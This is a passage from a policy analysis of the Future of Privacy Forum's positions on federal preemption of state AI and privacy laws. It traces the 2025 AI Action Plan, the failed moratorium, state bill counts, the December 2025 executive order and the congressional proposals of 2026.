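| Law | Result under FPF's test | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act | A strong federal framework replaces it | Inferred. FPF wanted to replace omnibus AI laws and complained of Colorado's influence, but did not name the Act |
| A state law that makes intimate deepfakes a crime | It stands unless federal law offers comparable protection | Stated |
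| A state law on library records | It stands on the same condition | Stated |
| New York City's rule that shops collecting biometric data must post signs at their entrances | It stands, as a rule on physical deployment | Stated. FPF cited the rule as an example |

The two middle results depend on what counts as "comparable". In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against sexually explicit deepfakes made without consent. Whether it makes a state's law redundant would depend on the details of both, such as the penalties and who can bring a case. The New York result is also narrower than it looks, because if the city also regulated what shops may do with customers' face scans, that rule would arguably govern data flows and so be a federal matter.

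Colorado's Act is the hardest case because the consumer privacy law that FPF's letter proposed might not cover discrimination by high-risk AI systems. If that law replaced the Act anyway, people in Colorado would lose protections without getting equivalent ones. FPF promised a "strong" framework but did not list what would make it strong. It applied the test of comparable protection explicitly only to the narrow laws.

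State laws on biometric data are also difficult, since they cover one kind of data but apply to many industries. In *Navigating Preemption through the Lens of Existing State Privacy Laws* (2021), the Future of Privacy Forum sorted state laws into seven groups and put biometric laws in the group for emerging subjects, along with laws on drones and connected cars. It suggested that Congress could protect particular laws with a savings clause, which lists the laws a federal statute leaves in place, but did not say whether biometric laws should be listed.

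Other groups rejected the bargain. EPIC wanted federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. Consumer Reports (2025) warned the same House working group that broad preemption would undo years of progress in the states and make it harder for them to respond to new threats. Existing federal laws have often let states add their own standards, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explained, and states have used that freedom to regulate new industries and kinds of data.

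The disagreement depends largely on how well one expects Congress to perform. If Congress passed a strong law and kept it up to date, most Americans would gain, since most states had no omnibus privacy law. But no comprehensive privacy bill had yet reached a vote of the full House or Senate, according to IAPP's *Federal privacy law analysis of comments to the House privacy working group* (2025). If Congress finds it so hard to pass one law, it may not revise it often, and the states could not step in meanwhile. FPF's request for ways to update the law partly addresses this concern, though FPF made it to accommodate AI development.

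### Standards and privacy-enhancing technologies

The other two recommendations were less contentious. FPF wanted the United States to stay closely involved in writing international AI standards, so that American companies could build products to one set of expectations. It praised the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency whose voluntary framework for managing AI risks many companies use. It also supported continued work through the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a NIST-led group that develops guidance on testing AI, and noted the growing network of similar institutes in other countries.

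FPF asked for federal money for research and standards on privacy-enhancing technologies. Its examples included homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and federated learning, in which many devices or institutions help train a model without sharing their raw data. It said that limited computing resources and unclear law were holding these methods back. A hospital may hesitate to pay for federated learning if no regulator will confirm that it satisfies privacy law. FPF's 2024 federal grants gave it a direct interest in this request, but its letter did not mention them.

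### What changed since 2024

Much of FPF's advice carried over from its two letters to the budget office. FPF again distinguished between those who build a system and those who use it, and again cited its workplace best practices, which it now described as in line with Vice President Vance's statement in Paris that AI policy should centre on workers.

The most obvious change is that the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) did not mention marginalised groups or discrimination in its 2025 advice. One of the three recommendations in its procurement letter of April 2024 had concerned the risks to such groups. That letter had also cited Colorado's bill, then still before the legislature, among the "leading proposed AI legislation" that recognised the special risks of automated decisions. In 2025 FPF cited Colorado as part of a "patchwork". It referred to civil rights law, but mainly as one of the general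 laws that preemption should leave alone. Its summary of its workplace best practices mentioned secrecy, human oversight and emotion inference, but left out the testing for bias.

In 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) emphasized regulatory burden instead. It had already warned in its letter on privacy impact assessments that needless AI assessments could be "burdensome", but only as a qualification. Now the concern was part of the case for preemption. FPF also quoted Trump's own 2019 order on AI, which said that the country must protect "civil liberties, privacy, and American values". This was shrewd, because it let FPF present privacy as something the president had already endorsed.

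Some of the difference comes from what each office asked. The budget office had asked how agencies should assess and buy AI, so preemption was irrelevant and the effect on the public was central. OSTP asked for national policy priorities, but it accepted comments on any relevant AI topic, so FPF could have raised discrimination. The fairer comparison is with FPF's March 2023 letter to NTIA, which asked for civil rights protections in a national privacy law. Two years later, FPF listed "fairness controls" for important decisions among the questions on which states might diverge, without recommending an answer.

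FPF may have judged that an administration hostile to "engineered social agendas" would ignore a request for civil rights protections in a privacy law, and so kept to points it might win. It has not explained the omission, which does not show that it had abandoned the position. But an official who read only this letter would not have learned that FPF wanted those protections.

### What the White House adopted

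The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It lists recommended actions for federal agencies under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan does not bind agencies, unlike the three executive orders that Trump issued with it.

The White House did not propose a federal privacy law. The full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) mentions privacy mostly in relation to the government's own data and systems. Under the plan, for example, agencies should protect confidentiality when they build scientific data sets and choose AI models in a way that complies with privacy law. The White House also wanted a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and orders, aimed at changing or dropping any that "unduly burden AI innovation". This could leave consumers' privacy less protected than before. The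 plan does include regulatory sandboxes, but FPF had suggested them as part of a privacy law.

The plan did not propose a statute to preempt state AI laws. Instead, the White House told OMB to work with agencies that have discretionary AI funds so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding money, and limit funding if the state's rules may make that funding less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI rules interfere with its duties. The White House added that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

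Preemption stops a state from enforcing its law, whereas a funding condition leaves the law in force but may cost the state money. If a state applied for a grant to bring AI into rural hospitals, an agency might decide that the state's testing requirements would slow the project and award it less. The state could accept the loss or change its law. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* doubted that this would affect California, the most likely target, very much, because so much of the industry is already there.

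The White House did not define a burdensome law, and StateScoop called AI-related funding a "potentially encyclopedic category". Tech Policy Press' *Trump AI Action Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution* argued that the test could reach state privacy laws and civil rights reporting requirements. FPF had sorted laws by their scope and subject and wanted a federal standard to replace those it would remove, while the White House sorted them by how much they might hinder AI and offered people in the affected states no replacement. A state could lose funding over a narrow law of the kind FPF wanted to protect if an agency judged the law burdensome.

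The plan comes closest to FPF's letter in its approach to standards. The White House gave NIST a leading role in developing national standards for fields such as health care and agriculture, and wanted NIST's AI consortium to work on interoperable ways of measuring AI systems. But it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from the risk framework that FPF had praised. Abroad, it put more weight on countering Chinese influence and opposing "burdensome regulations" than on cooperation between safety institutes.

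The plan does not name privacy-enhancing technologies. Its closest proposal is for secure computing environments at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, where approved users could run AI on restricted federal data. These environments control who can access the data but do not by themselves limit what the results reveal about individuals, which differential privacy does. An agency could use both, but the plan does not require it.

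The plan adopted something close to FPF's third recommendation and a small part of its fourth, but neither of the first two in the form FPF wanted. Even the match on standards is poor evidence of FPF's influence, because Trump's 2019 order had already called for technical standards, and industry groups such as the Business Software Alliance also wanted NIST to keep its role. FPF had allowed the government to reuse its letter without attribution, so the lack of a citation doesn't show whether the letter had any influence.

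OSTP began work on the plan's first action in September, when it asked the public in the Federal Register (2025) which federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI.

Searches turn up no FPF statement on the plan, so FPF's view of the funding provision is unknown. FPF does not appear among the reactions that Iyer (2025) collected the day after publication in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, or in Andrews's news report, *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. In Iyer's collection, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the work on evaluations and security but called the plan "highly unbalanced" and said the administration should not hinder states that were responding to real harms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, thought the White House had "charted a wise policy course", but wanted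 Congress to act because a future administration could easily undo much of it.

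## The attempts to block state AI laws, from May 2025

In May 2025, two months before the White House published its Action Plan, the House passed the budget bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. House Republicans had included a ten-year moratorium that would have kept states from enforcing most of their AI laws. This was a more direct attempt to stop states from regulating AI than the Action Plan, and the bill offered no federal rules to replace the state laws.

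### The ten-year moratorium

The Future of Privacy Forum's 2026 analysis, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, summarised the ban as covering state laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term included software that helps to "influence or replace human decision making", so the ban could apply to a simple scoring program as well as a chatbot. According to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, the bill did not explicitly define "regulating".

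States could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, and provisions that carried criminal penalties. For example, a state could still have used its ordinary civil rights law to sue a lender whose software discriminated by race, but it could not have enforced a special rule requiring the lender to test the software first.

The Senate considered the budget bill under a procedure that excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Its Commerce Committee therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. The committee proposed an extra $500 million for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, but the Center for American Progress (2025) thought the proposal's wording probably put the programme's full $42.5 billion at stake. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then cosponsored a compromise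 that shortened the moratorium to five years, but she later turned against it. She said that until Congress passed laws on children's online safety and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". In July senators voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Supporters of the moratorium objected mainly to the burden of state rules. The Progressive Policy Institute argued that hundreds of state bills could lead to duplicative and conflicting rules that would slow American developers while China moved ahead. It cited the example of privacy, where states had passed their own laws while Congress stalled. In the R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, supporters added that a pause would not leave people unprotected, because consumer protection, civil rights and product defect laws already apply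 to AI.

In IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers*, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the moratorium a ten-year "free pass" rather than an attempt to harmonise rules. She argued that states should not lose the right to protect their citizens when nobody at the federal level is doing so. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* reports other critics' argument that local officials are often the first to hear complaints about algorithms used in hiring, housing and schools.

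The moratorium's effect would therefore have depended largely on how well general law works without AI-specific rules. A job applicant who does not know that software rejected her is unlikely to bring a discrimination claim over it. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), FPF's review of that year's state bills, reports that consumer and labour advocates make this argument for disclosure rules. The moratorium would have suspended the disclosure rules that applied only to AI, making the general laws harder to use.

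The moratorium also put privacy law at more risk than R Street suggested. R Street said generally applicable privacy rules would not be affected, but state privacy regulators objected, in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), that the moratorium would stop states from enforcing laws on automated decisions. The agency was then writing such rules under California's privacy law, including a right to opt out. Because these rules single out automated decisions, a court might well have found that they were not generally applicable.

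### The moratorium and FPF's conditions for preemption

Searches found no FPF statement on the moratorium from the weeks when Congress was considering it. FPF's later accounts describe the proposal without endorsing or condemning it, as is its usual practice. But in a March 2025 letter, FPF had told the White House what it wanted from preemption. The comparison below is inferred from that letter and was not made by FPF.

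| FPF's condition | The House moratorium | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A strong federal framework replaces the state laws | It suspended state laws and replaced them with nothing | No |
| Companies stay subject to general law, such as civil rights and product liability | It exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology | Largely |
| Narrow protections stand unless federal law offers comparable protection | They stood only if they fell under an exception, whatever federal law offered | Mostly not |
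| States oversee AI in their own agencies, policing and classrooms | It had no clear exception for such oversight | Doubtful |

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots bans suppliers from selling users' identifiable health information and requires them to tell users that they are talking to AI. The moratorium would probably have suspended these rules, and nothing in the bill would have replaced them.

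FPF shared the supporters' concern about differing state rules but favored a federal privacy law as the remedy. Blackburn changed sides for a reason close to FPF's first condition.

### How many state AI laws are there?

FPF's main factual contribution to the debate was an October 2025 count of state AI bills by Gluck and colleagues. They tracked 210 bills, introduced in 42 states that year, that could affect how private companies build or use AI. They counted 20, about 9%, as "enacted", meaning that both chambers had passed them, but governors had signed only 11. The other nine, eight from California and one from New York, were awaiting a governor's decision. California's governor later vetoed some of the California bills, including ones on automated workplace decisions and children's chatbots.

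Other trackers found more than 1,000 bills. The National Conference of State Legislatures listed 1,033, including bills on school curricula and the criminal use of AI. FPF left out bills that only mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and whole subjects such as elections, housing, agriculture and public education, but it kept bills on government use of AI that were likely to affect vendors.

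In their supplement, Gluck and colleagues also sorted the conference's list by whether each bill placed obligations on industry. They put 295 bills in that group and 685 outside it, so fewer than a third of the bills they sorted would have bound companies. They do not explain why the two groups total 980, 53 fewer than the list.

FPF's own list has about 160 such bills, little more than half as many. Its exclusions probably explain part of the gap. For instance, FPF left out housing, though a bill on tenant-screening software could bind the companies that sell it. 210 is a better estimate than 1,033 of how many bills companies might have to comply with, though it may be somewhat low.

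FPF's totals also changed during the year. Its July preview, *2025 Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, used the same figure of 210 bills. The preview's heading announced 22 enacted laws, but its text and list gave 16, plus two awaiting signature. Six of the 16 dealt with government use of AI, and FPF removed them from the October total. That left ten, and Illinois's law on AI in therapy, signed in the meantime, made 11. New York's pending bill on advanced models and the eight from California bring the total to 20. Neither document explains the figure of 22.

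The October report's introduction describes most of the enacted bills as concerning government use or investment, but an endnote excludes laws solely about government use from the 20. The list of bills supports the endnote. This affects the 9% figure, because FPF removed government-use laws from the bills that passed but not from the 210 introduced. As a share of the roughly 160 bills that placed obligations on industry, the 20 amount to about one in eight.

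These choices matter because supporters of preemption often cite the number of bills as evidence of a "patchwork". Bills that fail have no legal effect, and the 20 laws FPF counted came from only ten states. However, that count leaves out laws from earlier years, such as Colorado's AI Act, and one large state's law can affect products sold nationwide.

A better measure would be how often the laws conflict. In New York, a companion chatbot must tell users that it is not human at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Maine requires a clear notice but does not specify when. A company could probably satisfy both by following New York's schedule everywhere. The laws on mental health chatbots are harder to reconcile. Utah allows these chatbots under certain conditions, whereas Nevada forbids companies to offer AI as mental health care, so a company could not offer the same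 product as therapy in both states. FPF's comparisons of what the laws require are therefore more useful here than any of the totals.

They also show states moving away from broad laws. In 2025, no state enacted a standalone law like Colorado's. Virginia's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it, and Connecticut's Senate cut its bill down mainly to disclosure requirements before the bill failed. Gluck and colleagues found eight new laws and regulations, some not yet final, that require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI or subject to its decisions. Fewer laws required impact assessments or risk management programmes, and some of those that did were lenient. Montana, for example, accepts a plan that a company has already prepared under federal rules.

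This trend weakens the claim that states were rushing to impose heavy burdens. It may also partly reflect federal pressure, since some of these sessions took place under the threat of a moratorium. In *The State of State AI* (2025), its summary of the report, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that states had tried to act as "laboratories of democracy". It left open whether federal standards should follow.

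### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters of the moratorium tried to revive it in the annual defence bill, but bipartisan opposition stopped them again, according to Sidley's *Unpacking the December 11, 2025 Executive Order* (2025). Trump then acted without Congress, calling for one national standard, "not 50 discordant State ones", in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

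A president cannot cancel a state law by order. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, wrote that Trump's order "does not, and could not" preempt any state AI law. Trump instead told federal officials to find other ways to pressure states.

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It could argue, for example, that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it.
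- **Funding.** The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with such laws would lose BEAD money meant for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants unless states agreed not to enforce such laws during the grant period.
- **The Federal Communications Commission (FCC).** Its chairman had to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
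- **The Federal Trade Commission (FTC).** Its chairman had to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

Under the Action Plan, agencies were already supposed to limit AI funding where a state's rules might make that funding less effective. The order went further by raising the possibility of binding agreements with states. A state that agreed not to enforce its AI laws in return for a grant would in effect accept a temporary moratorium.

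The FTC's task rests on a contested theory. For example, a model might predict that applicants from one neighbourhood are more likely to default on loans, and a state's discrimination law might lead the developer to adjust the scores. Trump's theory implies that the adjusted scores could deceive customers, so the developer cannot obey the state without breaking federal law. But as Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *A view from DC*, the FTC would have to show that the output was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affected their decision. A clear disclosure could prevent that, and if the developer can obey both laws by explaining the adjustment, there is little conflict for federal law to resolve.

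The order exempted child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI, but only from the legislation that White House advisers were to draft for Congress. These exceptions do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* attributes the exceptions to pressure from Republican states such as Florida. The law firm also thought Trump was targeting laws specifically about AI, rather than comprehensive privacy or biometric laws. If so, he was not targeting the state privacy laws that FPF most wanted a federal law to replace.

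FPF's known analysis of the order is brief. Tatiana Rice, who directs FPF's work on US legislation, and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP covered the order in their spring 2026 slides, *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*. They noted that it "does not itself preempt" state laws and reported "no movement" from the task force. They also advised their audience not to "count on a federal uniform standard".

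### Preemption in 2026

The Justice Department had set up the task force on 9 January, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape*. The description "no movement" was soon out of date, if it was not already. The department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a law based mainly on notice, which the governor signed on 14 May. The new law drops the duty of care, risk management programmes and risk assessments. EPIC complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements.

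The lawsuits may have sped up this change, but they don't fully explain it. Colorado's legislators had been arguing about the Act since 2025, when they delayed it by five months, and other states were already choosing disclosure over broader duties.

Trump had given the FTC's chairman until March to issue a statement, but the commission did not ask for comment on a draft until 1 July. In the draft, it argued that federal law implicitly preempts a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

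Meanwhile, in March 2026, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. States would keep their general laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. Two of these exceptions match FPF's conditions. But the White House wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard and no new federal regulator. It asked Congress to affirm existing privacy protections for children and did not ask for a comprehensive privacy law.

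In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. In return, developers of the most powerful models would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors.

FPF's fullest statement on preemption in 2026 was its analysis of this draft. FPF called the clause "far narrower" than the 2025 moratorium, but warned that many state laws do not neatly separate development from deployment. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one that made a company change how it trains or tests a chatbot before release might not. FPF expected the clause to most affect California's and New York's laws on advanced models and a similar bill in Illinois.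 It did not say whether Congress should pass the draft.

By FPF's 2025 test of comparable protection, applied here by inference, the draft is mixed: it would replace state safety duties with similar federal ones, but it could preempt state laws on training data without replacing them. State legislators made much the same objection in a letter quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), giving consumer privacy and discrimination as examples. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption clause.

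States kept legislating. In its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), FPF counted nearly 100 bills on chatbots alone and described an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape". The federal privacy law that FPF wanted made little progress. House Republicans introduced a bill, the SECURE Data Act, with strong preemption and no right for individuals to sue. By September 2026, experts thought Congress was highly unlikely to pass any such law that year, according to *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026).

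At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a general preemption of state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan have now introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general law, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors and states' own procurement. In November Trahan proposed leaving states more power through "floor preemption", which would let them keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, which may help Trahan.

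FPF has no known position on the FRONTIER Act. A federal floor would address FPF's worry about losing state protections, but it fits poorly with the uniform national rules FPF asked for in 2025, because companies would still have to follow stricter state laws. It is closer to what EPIC wanted.
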